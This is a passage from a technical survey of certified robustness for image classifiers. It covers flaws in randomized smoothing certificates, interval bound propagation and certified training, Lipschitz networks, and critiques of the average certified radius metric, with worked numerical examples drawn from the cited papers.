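Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of every addition. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses this rounding to produce a false certificate with a one-line classifier. The classifier subtracts a fixed number a from its input, adds a back, and returns class 1 if the result equals the input exactly. It would always return 1 in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes its output depend on whether the input could have come from adding noise to a.

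With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of a get class 1, which gives a Clopper–Pearson radius of 1.9. But only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 get class 1, so the prediction is different at 0, which is 0.82 from a. A larger version of the trick gives all of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images (sorted into two classes) a certified radius of 3, although each has an adversarial example within 1.

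Ordinary networks show no sign of this problem. When Voráček and Hein recomputed the certificates of four trained CIFAR-10 networks with a sound method, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The danger is that a dishonest developer could cause the problem deliberately, which Voráček and Hein compare to car makers building engines that recognised emissions tests. A regulator given a network and its certificates couldn't rule this out by inspecting the certificates.

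The repair adds little computing time for images, whose pixel values are whole numbers. The program draws each noisy pixel directly as a whole number, with probabilities computed to high precision, which avoids uncontrolled rounding. Mathematically, this adds a rounding step to the start of the base network, and the theorem still applies because it holds for any base network. With the repair, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 when the program reused one set of noise for all images.

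A certificate can also be wrong when a system discards noisy copies on which the network is unsure and counts votes only among the rest, as some systems do. If nine in ten copies are discarded and class A gets 90% of the surviving votes, only 9% of all noisy copies are both kept and labelled A, and the theorem applies to that 9%. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example with σ = 1. The filter keeps points below −1, which get class 0, and points above 1, which get class 1. At −0.1, class 0 has 57.6% of the surviving votes, which suggests a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at 0, a distance of 0.1. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives shares of 18.4% and 13.6%, and the runner-up formula then returns exactly 0.1. This correction needs no extra runs of the network. The paper also reports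 actual label changes within the radii wrongly computed for a published filter.

### Approximations that replace sampling

Since sampling takes up most of the computing time, several groups have tried to predict its result. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) train a second network to predict the vote counts from the clean image. This cuts the time to certify a CIFAR-10 image from 11.5 seconds to about 25 milliseconds. The method puts the predicted counts into the Clopper–Pearson formula as if they came from real draws, but the formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for prediction error. On 19% to 23% of test images, the predicted radius was larger than the sampled one, by about 30% on average. Some of these radii may still be valid, because sampling underestimates the radius, but nothing proves that they are. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that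 the method lacks mathematical support.

Lin and colleagues state that their approximation preserves formal guarantees. The method replaces the network near the input with a linear function, estimates how Gaussian noise would spread the class scores, approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, and draws 100,000 samples from it. The confidence bound is valid for the Dirichlet distribution. Their theorem limits the gap between the Dirichlet and the distribution it approximates, but only for small enough spreads and with an unspecified constant. The theorem does not cover the linear approximation. They justify that step for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 norm of about 27.7.

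The reported results suggest a large gap between the approximation and ordinary sampling. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and no noise in training, sampling certified 0.8% of images at a radius of 0.5, while the approximation certified 81.1%. Certifying that radius at this σ requires the correct class to have at least 84% of the votes. Sampling could establish even a bare majority for the correct class on only 8.4% of images. If both figures describe the same network, the approximation overstated the vote share on more than 70% of the test images, and its high score is evidence that the certificate is invalid.

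A predictor that takes little compute can still be useful if it is checked against real draws. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calibrates such a predictor against a certificate that takes far more compute, so that the average rate of false approvals stays below a chosen level. The guarantee is valid, but it holds on average over inputs and not for each one, so the false approvals could all fall on one kind of image.

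### Forced abstentions

Certification can happen in advance, but a deployed smoothed classifier has to handle each query as it arrives, usually with far fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure, PREDICT, counts the votes for the two leading classes and tests whether a tie between them could explain the difference. It returns the leading class if the test rejects a tie at level α, and abstains otherwise. The probability that it returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true prediction is at most α.

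An attacker can cause abstentions without leaving the certified ball. In the earlier example with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.5, inside the certified radius of 0.64, can lower the share of A to 61%. The exact smoothed classifier still returns A. But with 100 draws and α = 0.001, PREDICT needs 67 votes to return A if all the other votes go to one rival, so it would abstain about 87% of the time. On unattacked ImageNet images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

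More draws are one repair. With 1,000 of them, PREDICT would almost always answer in this example. The other is to certify a smaller radius within which A keeps a comfortable lead. By the half-space argument, A keeps at least a share s of the votes within

σ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(s)).

For s = 0.8, this radius is 0.22, about a third of the original, and 100 draws are nearly always enough within it. If a developer reports the full radius but deploys PREDICT with 100 draws, the certificate applies to a different classifier from the one users get.

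### Dimension and the l-infinity norm

Gaussian noise certifies l2 balls, and an l2 ball contains an l-infinity ball only if it reaches that ball's corners. Covering an l-infinity radius of 8/255 therefore requires an l2 radius of 8/255 × √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. This is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 but 12.2 for ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels. With 100,000 draws, certifying a radius of 12.2 requires σ to be at least 3.2, but in Cohen and colleagues' tests, ordinary accuracy had already fallen to 44% at σ = 1.0. Their ImageNet l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness when every pixel can change, but only by up to a third of a brightness step.

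Larger images tolerate stronger noise, but this only keeps the problem from getting worse. The l2 radius grows as fast as √d, so the l-infinity radius, which is the l2 radius divided by √d, stays the same.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms. Bhardwaj and colleagues recount that later work found the certified radius falls as the dimension grows for l-infinity and every other l-p norm with p above 2. For the l2 norm, the certified radius falls short of the smoothed classifier's true radius partly because the certificate uses so little information about the base network. For instance, the base network that is wrong only between −0.61 and 0.61 gets a certified radius of 0.1 at x = 0 with σ = 1, although its majority vote is right everywhere. Votes under a second noise level would supply some of the missing information. *Towards Evading the Limits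 of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) compares certificates based on a finite set of noise distributions with the perfect certificate for the same smoothed classifier.

### Shrinking class regions

Strong noise can also prevent a class from winning the vote at any input. Suppose a base network assigns a class only to points within a distance of 20 from some CIFAR-10 image. At σ = 0.25 the noise vector has length about 13.9, so every noisy copy of that image stays inside the region and gets that class's vote. At σ = 0.5 the length is about 27.7, so every copy lands outside and the class loses the vote even at the centre of its region.

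*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) proves that bounded regions shrink in this way as σ grows, as do some unbounded ones, such as narrow wedges. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy on the worst class fell from 67.8% at σ = 0.12 to 42.4% at σ = 0.5 and 20.8% at σ = 1.0, while accuracy on the best class fell from 93.4% to 81.9% and then 72.8%. Accuracy fell most on cats. These networks had been trained on noise of the same strength, so noise augmentation does not solve the problem.

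The certificates remain valid, but a single certified accuracy does not show which classes benefit from them. Reporting certified accuracy for each class would at least reveal the disparity. A smaller σ reduces the disparity but also makes the certified radii smaller.

### Is an error chance of 0.1% acceptable?

On a test set of 10,000 images, α = 0.001 allows up to ten false certificates on average, which can raise the measured certified accuracy by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. Cohen and colleagues treat this error as negligible, and it is negligible for comparing methods. But at the same α, a service that certifies a million inputs a day could issue up to 1,000 false certificates daily on average.

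*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) points out that security engineers use "certification" in a stronger sense, to mean a proof that a program does exactly what its specification requires. A certified compiler, for instance, always translates legal code correctly or reports an error. A guarantee that may fail once in 1,000 uses does not count as a certificate by that standard.

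The size of the error allowance α is a weak basis for this objection. Lowering α from 0.1% to one in a billion reduces the largest possible radius with 100,000 draws from 3.81σ to 3.53σ, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet depends little on α. The errors are also nearly always tiny. The probability of drawing a sample that makes a p_A of 0.98 pass as 0.99, which would inflate the radius from 2.05σ to 2.33σ, is below 10^(−160). The one exception is Voráček's randomised version of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is never looser on average and uses the error allowance in full. When all the votes agree, it has a 0.1% chance of returning an unlimited radius, which is acceptable in a benchmark but makes it a poor choice for a security system.

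The error chance α is calculated for noise that the defender draws independently after the attacker has fixed the input. At α = 0.001, an attacker who can keep the vote near a tie and submit the same image 10,000 times gets up to ten wrong answers from PREDICT on average. Reusing one set of noise for every image, as in the fast version of Voráček and Hein's method, keeps each certificate valid but lets the failures occur together. If the attacker can predict or tamper with the random number generator, the stated error chance no longer applies.

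## Losses that estimate or bound the worst case

Randomized smoothing certifies a second classifier built from the trained network. To certify the trained network itself, developers can use bounding methods, which compute an upper bound on its worst-case loss. Attacks give a lower bound on the same loss, and developers can train the network to minimize either bound.

### Four losses at one input

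Consider a tiny network with two inputs and two classes. The margin of the correct class is

m = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂) − 1,

and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The input is (1, 0), and an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.25.

| Loss | Where it comes from | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | the unaltered input (1, 0) | 1 | 0.313 |
| Attack-found loss | one short gradient step, to (0.875, 0) | 0.75 | 0.387 |
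| True worst-case loss | the worst allowed input, (0.75, 0) | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Computed upper bound | interval bound propagation, explained below | 0 | 0.693 |

The true worst case is easy to find here because both relu inputs stay positive for every allowed change. The x₂ terms then cancel, leaving a margin of 2x₁ − 1, which the attacker minimizes by lowering x₁ by 0.25.

The four losses are in this ascending order for every network, provided the attack includes the unaltered input among its candidates. In practice, only the upper bound can certify a large network, which it does when it is below ln 2. In the example the bound is exactly ln 2, so the input is not certified, even though the network is robust there.

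With more than two classes, the test on margins can prove robustness in cases where the test on the loss can't. For example, if a program proves that the correct class beats each of nine others by at least 0.5, the network is robust, but the bound on the loss is 1.87, which is too high to prove robustness.

### Adversarial training and failed attacks

Adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, uses the loss found by an attack. For each image in a batch, the program runs an attack within the allowed ball, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at the altered image.

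Adversarial training reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This bound can fall because the network has become more robust or because the attack has become worse at finding errors, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients don't help an attacker find nearby errors. Multiplying the tiny network's margin by 200 changes no prediction and no robust radius. But the loss at (1, 0) is now about e^(−200), which a computer working in single precision rounds to zero, along with its gradient. If the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.6, an attack that follows the gradient of the loss never leaves (1, 0) and returns a loss of zero. An attack that follows the gradient of the margin reaches (0.4, 0) in one step, where the loss is 40.

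Much of defensive distillation's apparent success came from vanishing gradients of this kind. The CVaR-trained network in the *PRBench* comparison shows a similar warning sign, since it did well under one standard attack and failed completely under another.

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden failure during adversarial training, typically when the attack takes only one large step. Wong, Rice and Kolter described it in *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020). On CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, one-step training from the unaltered image produced a network with about 85% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% under a 50-step attack. Random starting points and a step of 10/255 raised accuracy under the 50-step attack to about 46%, but a step of 16/255 caused the failure again. A single large step lands at or near the edge of the ball of allowed perturbations, so a network can learn to classify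 images correctly at the centre and edge but not in between. The training loss stays low because it measures performance only against the weak one-step attack, so it doesn't reveal the failure.

Adversarial training doesn't produce certificates, even when it works well. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, with ten attack steps per image. The network correctly classified 88.23% of unaltered test images and 73.26% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. A verifier given up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At 8/255, a second network scored 41.62% under attack, and the verifier certified none of the 500. The networks are probably robust on many of the uncertified images, but on this evidence the first network's robust accuracy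 could be anywhere between about 1% and 73%.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every number inside the network, one layer at a time. On the tiny network it works as follows:

1. Start with the allowed inputs. x₁ lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and x₂ between −0.25 and 0.25. The centre of this box is (1, 0) and its half-width is 0.25 in each direction.
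2. Pass the box through the first layer. The centre goes through the weights as usual, and the half-widths go through the absolute values of the weights. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ get a centre of 1 and a half-width of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so each lies between 0.5 and 1.5.
3. Apply relu to both ends of each interval. Here nothing changes, because all the limits are positive.
4. Add the two intervals and subtract 1. The margin lies between 0 and 2.

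The true margin lies between 0.5 and 1.5. A margin of 0 would require x₂ to be −0.25 in the first sum and 0.25 in the second, which is impossible, but the method misses this because the intervals don't record that both sums use the same x₂. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to r, the method gives a lower bound of 1 − 4r on the margin, while the true minimum is 1 − 2r for r up to 0.5. The method therefore certifies robustness only for r below 0.25, although the network is robust for all r below 0.5.

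A tighter method, called DeepPoly or CROWN, bounds each number by linear formulas in the inputs instead of by two constants. In the example, the formulas pass through both relus unchanged, x₂ cancels, and the method finds the exact lowest margin of 0.5. When the input to a relu could have either sign, the method must bound the relu between two straight lines, which makes the result somewhat loose again.

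Complete verifiers remove this slack with branch and bound. They split an uncertain ReLU into negative and positive cases, bound each case separately, and split again where necessary. This can raise certified accuracy substantially. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists earlier results for a CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, where certified accuracy rose from 51.35% with bounds alone to 63.24% with branch and bound. For another network at 8/255, it rose from 34.64% to 35.44%.

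### What a low mean bound guarantees

Certified training includes a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss in its training objective. In its simplest form, it computes interval bounds for each training image, puts the lowest margins those bounds allow into the cross-entropy formula, and adjusts the weights to reduce the result.

The mean of this bound gives a guarantee for the trained network that the mean clean loss cannot give. If the method fails to certify an input, at least one wrong class has a margin bound of zero or less. That class alone contributes at least 1 to the sum inside the logarithm, so the bound on the loss is at least ln 2. With U as the mean of the bound over a set of inputs, Markov's inequality gives

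uncertified share ≤ U / ln 2.

If U is 0.2, at most 28.9% of the inputs are uncertified. The network classifies the rest, at least 71.1%, correctly at every point in the perturbation set. The argument does not use noise and has no error probability.

The guarantee requires an average computed with the finished weights and the full radius, so the running average in a training log is again not enough. Training usually starts with a radius of zero and raises it slowly, which took 80 passes through the data in De Palma's experiments on CIFAR-10. As with the smoothed loss, the guarantee covers only the inputs in the average.

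At larger radii, the mean interval bound is usually too high to be very useful. A network with a certified accuracy of 35% must have a mean bound of at least 0.65 × ln 2, or 0.45, on the same images. Researchers therefore count the certified images and report their share instead of inferring it from the mean.

### The paradox of certified training

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) examines whether tighter bounds, which certify more inputs on a fixed network, also make a better training loss. The researchers trained the same MNIST network with five bounding methods at an l-infinity radius of 0.3 and certified each result with the method used in training. They measured each method's tightness on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

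| Bounding method | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals, the loosest method, certified 29.0% of inputs, while the tighter methods certified between 20.0% and 24.3%, though CROWN ran out of memory. A tighter method certified more than intervals in only one of six combinations of dataset and network, by 0.7 percentage points.

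The problem is finding good weights, not tightness itself. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one method is strictly tighter than another, the best certified accuracy it allows over all possible weights is at least as high. hBox is strictly tighter than intervals, so some weights do at least as well with hBox as the best weights do with intervals, but gradient descent didn't find them.

Their explanation starts with discontinuity. For example, the function relu(x + w) + 1, where x and the weight w both lie between −1 and 1, has a minimum over x of 1 for every w. CROWN encloses the relu between straight lines and switches to a different lower line when w passes zero. Its lower bound is 1 for w up to zero, then drops to just above 0 and climbs back as w increases. At w = 0.01 the bound is 0.01, and decreasing w slightly would raise it to 1. But the gradient points toward larger w, where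 the bound doesn't reach 1 until w = 1. Interval propagation gives the correct minimum of 1 for every w.

The other part of the explanation is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a line, interval bounds are piecewise linear, while DeepZ and CROWN bounds can be ratios of polynomials, with degrees up to 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers and 100 neurons in each layer. Such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. The figure of 60,000 is only an upper limit, but sensitivity could explain why DeepZ does badly even though its bounds are continuous.

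The best evidence that discontinuous bounds can make training fail comes from an experiment that deliberately widened the intervals. One version widened every interval by 2 at each end before each ReLU. Other versions widened them by smaller amounts that jumped as the interval's limits changed, which made the bounds strictly tighter but discontinuous. On MNIST, the continuous version reached a certified accuracy of 73.4%. The version with the fewest jumps reached 78.3%, as its tighter bounds would suggest. With more frequent jumps, accuracy fell to 68.0%, then 24.9%, and finally 11.3%, the score of a network that always answers "1", even though these bounds were also tighter than the continuous version's.

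Jovanović and colleagues also tried to fix the tighter methods by changing how they enclose the ReLU. Improving one property often worsened another, and none of the modified methods beat plain interval bounds.

### Averaging over the weights

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, leave the bounds alone and smooth the training loss. If L(θ) is the loss for weights θ, they minimise

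L_σ(θ) = mean over ζ of L(θ + ζ),

where ζ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noise goes into the weights and not the inputs, so this has little in common with randomized smoothing. The finished network runs once per prediction, without noise, and its certificates come from a verifier.

Averaging turns the jumps in the bound into slopes. In the example with w = 0.01 and σ = 0.05, the gradient of the averaged bound is about −7.2 instead of +1, so it has the correct sign. The choice of σ matters because too little noise leaves the bad optima in place and too much moves or flattens the good ones.

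PGPE, one of their two algorithms, evaluates the loss at 256 copies of the weights, perturbed in pairs of opposite directions, and estimates the slope from the differences in loss. The table gives certified accuracy for a small network, measured with the same complete verifier throughout.

| Dataset and l-infinity radius | Intervals, ordinary | Intervals, smoothed | DeepPoly, ordinary | DeepPoly, smoothed |
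|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, DeepPoly beat intervals in every row, so the paradox disappeared. It also beat ordinary interval training at the two smaller radii, but ordinary interval training was still the best of the four methods at the two larger ones. PGPE is a weak optimiser because 256 samples explore very few of the directions in which the weights can move. It made interval training worse in every row, but DeepPoly still improved in three. The comparison is imperfect because the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks.

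The other algorithm, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at two perturbed copies of the weights and is up to 40 times faster. It doesn't always recover the slope of the smoothed loss. In the example above, averaging gradients would give about +0.6, because the gradient at any single point doesn't include the jump. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, RGS still raised the certified accuracy of DeepPoly training from 53.16% to 54.91% on a network called CNN5, where the best competing method reached 53.81%. On a wider version of CNN5, DeepPoly training with RGS reached 59.34% and the competing method 56.36%. DeepPoly is too slow for the larger CNN7 network that most recent work uses, on which the competing method certifies more than 63%.

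### Mixing an attack with a bound

That competitor, MTL-IBP, is one of several methods that keep the loose interval bound but give it only part of the weight. Its loss is

(1 − α) × attack-found loss + α × interval bound.

CC-IBP mixes the margins in the same way and then computes the loss. SABR computes the interval bound over a smaller box around the point that the attack found. If α = 0.5, SABR's box is half as wide as the full box, and the attack finds the worst point, the three losses in the tiny network are 0.584, 0.576 and 0.576. All lie between the true worst case of 0.474 and the interval bound of 0.693.

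A mixed loss need not be an upper bound, though. With α = 0.1 and the weaker attack in the first table, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.418, which is below the true worst case. Only its interval-bound term provides a guarantee. Since the attack term is never negative, a mean mixed loss of M implies that at most a fraction M/(α ln 2) of the inputs are uncertified. De Palma's settings for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 are α = 0.5 at 8/255 and α = 0.004 at 2/255. At 2/255, M would have to be below 0.0028 for this limit to fall below 100% of inputs. The certificates come from a verifier run on the trained network.

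The mixture helps mainly at small radii. Among the best earlier results that De Palma collects for CIFAR-10, interval training at radius 2/255 reaches 68.06% ordinary accuracy and 56.18% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reaches 78.82% and 64.41%. At 8/255, interval training reaches 48.94% and 34.97%, and MTL-IBP reaches 54.28% and 35.41%, so ordinary accuracy improves but certified accuracy barely changes.

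### Robust teachers

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certifiable ones, so De Palma's CC-Dist method uses one as a teacher. The teacher computes its features, the numbers that enter its last layer, for the unaltered image. A student network of the same design trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty on the squared distance between its features and the teacher's. The student's features come from the attacked image and are widened into a range by a fraction α of the interval bounds. The penalty uses the largest distance within that range.

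| Images and l-infinity radius | Ordinary accuracy, CC-IBP | Ordinary accuracy, CC-Dist | Certified accuracy, CC-IBP | Certified accuracy, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

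These are means over six training runs. Every improvement except the one in certified accuracy at 8/255 is too large to be explained by variation between runs. The student whose teacher had a certified accuracy of 1.2% reached 64.4% on the same 500 images, so it gained accuracy from the teacher without becoming as hard to verify. The extra certificates increase verification time, which De Palma estimates at about 30 hours for a CC-Dist network on the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255, compared with 20 for CC-IBP.

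Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. Their loss, AD-CERT, combines the interval bound with a measure of how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the unaltered one. They prove that the distance term has the same gradients as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. Under the same conditions, certified accuracy was up to 5.40 points higher with AD-CERT than with feature distillation.

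The teacher term in AD-CERT penalizes disagreement with the teacher, not with the label, so it can be zero at an image that both networks misclassify. It is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and only the interval term can support a certificate.

### How much of the progress is real

Each of these methods has many settings, such as the learning rate, the radius used in training and the weight α. Kaulen and colleagues suspected that uneven tuning had distorted the published comparisons. They tuned each method with 300 automated trials per benchmark, looking for the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy rather than a single best configuration. Each pair of figures in the table lists ordinary accuracy first, then certified accuracy.

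| Images and l-infinity radius | Training | Earlier publication | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals | 66.84% / 52.85% | 71.40% / 55.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 81.96% / 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 79.95% / 63.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals | 48.94% / 34.97% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
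| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 55.29% / 34.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Intervals | 25.92% / 17.87% | 34.24% / 20.79% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 39.80% / 30.45% |

At the smaller radii the mixed losses keep a clear lead, though on TinyImageNet tuning alone improved results more than most new methods did. At 8/255 the lead is almost gone, with another retuned setting of plain interval training certifying 35.35%, about as much as any mixed loss in the comparison. On MNIST at 0.3, the best retuned interval network certified 94.00% and the best mixed one 93.73%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that performance at larger radii has stalled. Plain interval training had looked worse partly because later researchers dropped its gradual transition from the clean loss to the bound, which turned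 out to matter a lot.

All of these figures, old and new, come from settings chosen using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues instead held out a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images to choose the settings, the results on the test images were almost always worse. Part of that drop may come from having fewer images left for training, but they conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated performance on new images. This casts doubt on what share of new images will get a certificate, but it doesn't invalidate any certificate.

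### Lipschitz networks

Another way to bound the worst case is to build a network whose scores cannot change quickly as the input moves. A margin has a Lipschitz bound K if moving the input by an l2 distance r changes the margin by at most K × r. If the margin is m, no change shorter than m/K can alter the prediction. Subtracting K × r from every margin before computing the loss also gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which can be used for training.

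For a deep network, one can multiply the largest stretching factors of the layers. In the tiny network, both weight layers have a factor of √2 and relu doesn't stretch anything, so K is 2. The margin at (1, 0) is 1, so the certified l2 radius is 0.5, which is exact. The corners of the square that the attacker can reach are 0.354 away, inside that radius, so this method certifies the input that interval propagation failed to certify.

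The product works well here because the first layer's matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, which stretches all directions equally. With other matrices, the product can be a very loose bound. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, but the product of their factors is 100, so the certified radius would be 100 times too small.

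In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) therefore build a network almost entirely from orthogonal matrices. An ordinary gradient step would destroy orthogonality, so they instead update each matrix by multiplying it by a very nearly orthogonal matrix close to the identity, which they compute from a few terms of a power series. After every pass through the data, they replace each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one to keep small errors from building up.

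Image networks usually combine neighbouring pixels with convolutions, which compute weighted sums over small patches. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on one channel, with wrap-around at the edges, preserves all distances only if exactly one weight is nonzero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing. Its nonlinear step takes the absolute values of some channels.

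| Images and l2 radius | Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
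| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At equal size, LipNeXt is only slightly better than BRONet, the strongest earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison. Its main advantage is that it can be scaled up. On 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, increasing size alone eventually lowers certified accuracy through robust overfitting. At a radius of 108/255, it fell from 45.9% to 43.3% between the two LipNeXt networks in the table. With additional computer-generated training images, a network with 512 million parameters reached 55.8% at that radius.

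These radii are in the l2 norm, so the figures don't compare directly with the interval-based ones. But an l2 ball of radius 108/255 in 3,072 dimensions contains the l-infinity ball of radius 1.95/255, so the 55.8% also holds at that l-infinity radius. The best interval-based networks certify about 64% at a slightly larger radius, 2/255. SortNet is designed for the l-infinity norm, and its scores cannot change by more than the largest change to any input value. At the larger radius of 8/255, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 40.39% in De Palma's comparison, about five points above the best network trained with interval bounds.

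The l2 results can be compared directly with those of randomized smoothing. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, LipNeXt's 22.4% is below the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019 and the 50.1% that UCAN reached in 2025. But LipNeXt's certificate covers the trained network itself, has no sampling error and takes one run of the network instead of 100,000.

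## Averages of certified radii as a measure of progress

When two methods each have higher certified accuracy at some radii, the figures don't say which is better overall. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, for example, MACER beat SmoothAdv at radii of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 but lost at 0.75, with 43% against 47%. Zhai and colleagues therefore also reported a single number, the average certified radius (ACR):

ACR = (1/n) × the sum of the certified radii of the correctly classified test inputs,

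where n is the size of the whole test set, so misclassified inputs count as zero. MACER's ACR was 0.556 and SmoothAdv's was 0.538.

ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. An input with a certified radius of 0.8 counts as certified at every radius up to 0.8, so it adds 0.8/n to the area, where n is the number of test inputs. ACR therefore gives equal weight to certified accuracy at every radius. This weighting would suit a developer who knew that the attacker's strength was equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum.

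The average certified radius can mislead even when every radius in it is valid, because it doesn't show how the radii are spread over the inputs. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop using this metric.

### A classifier that ignores its input

Their first argument is a theorem: for any classification problem and any number M, a classifier that always returns the same class can have an ACR above M. With K classes, the most common one makes up at least 1/K of the test set. The constant classifier gets these inputs right with unanimous votes, so each of them gets the largest radius that N draws can certify. Hence

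ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

which grows without limit as N increases. It exceeds M once N is above ln α / ln Φ(KM/σ). (The printed proof has this ratio upside down, but the argument is sound.)

A constant classifier's ACR grows extremely slowly with the number of draws. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and the usual 100,000 draws, it is only 0.19, compared with 0.562 for a network trained on noisy images. Reaching 0.76 would take about 4 × 10^52 draws per image. No one could top a CIFAR-10 ranking this way, but the theorem does prove that a classifier can have a high ACR while getting every class but one wrong.

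With two classes, the problem appears at realistic numbers of noise samples. Suppose each class makes up half of the test set, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every input.

| Draws per input | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% right on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
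| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking flips twice, although neither classifier changes. The exact budgets at which it flips don't matter much, because the last two gaps are tiny and the figures assume that exactly 90% of the sampled votes are right. The gap at large budgets matters more, because it makes a classifier that is wrong on half of the inputs look much more robust than one that is right on all of them. With 100,000 draws, the constant classifier scores 1.90, while the other stays below 1.28 because more draws can only bring its estimated vote share closer to 90%.

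### Why easy inputs dominate

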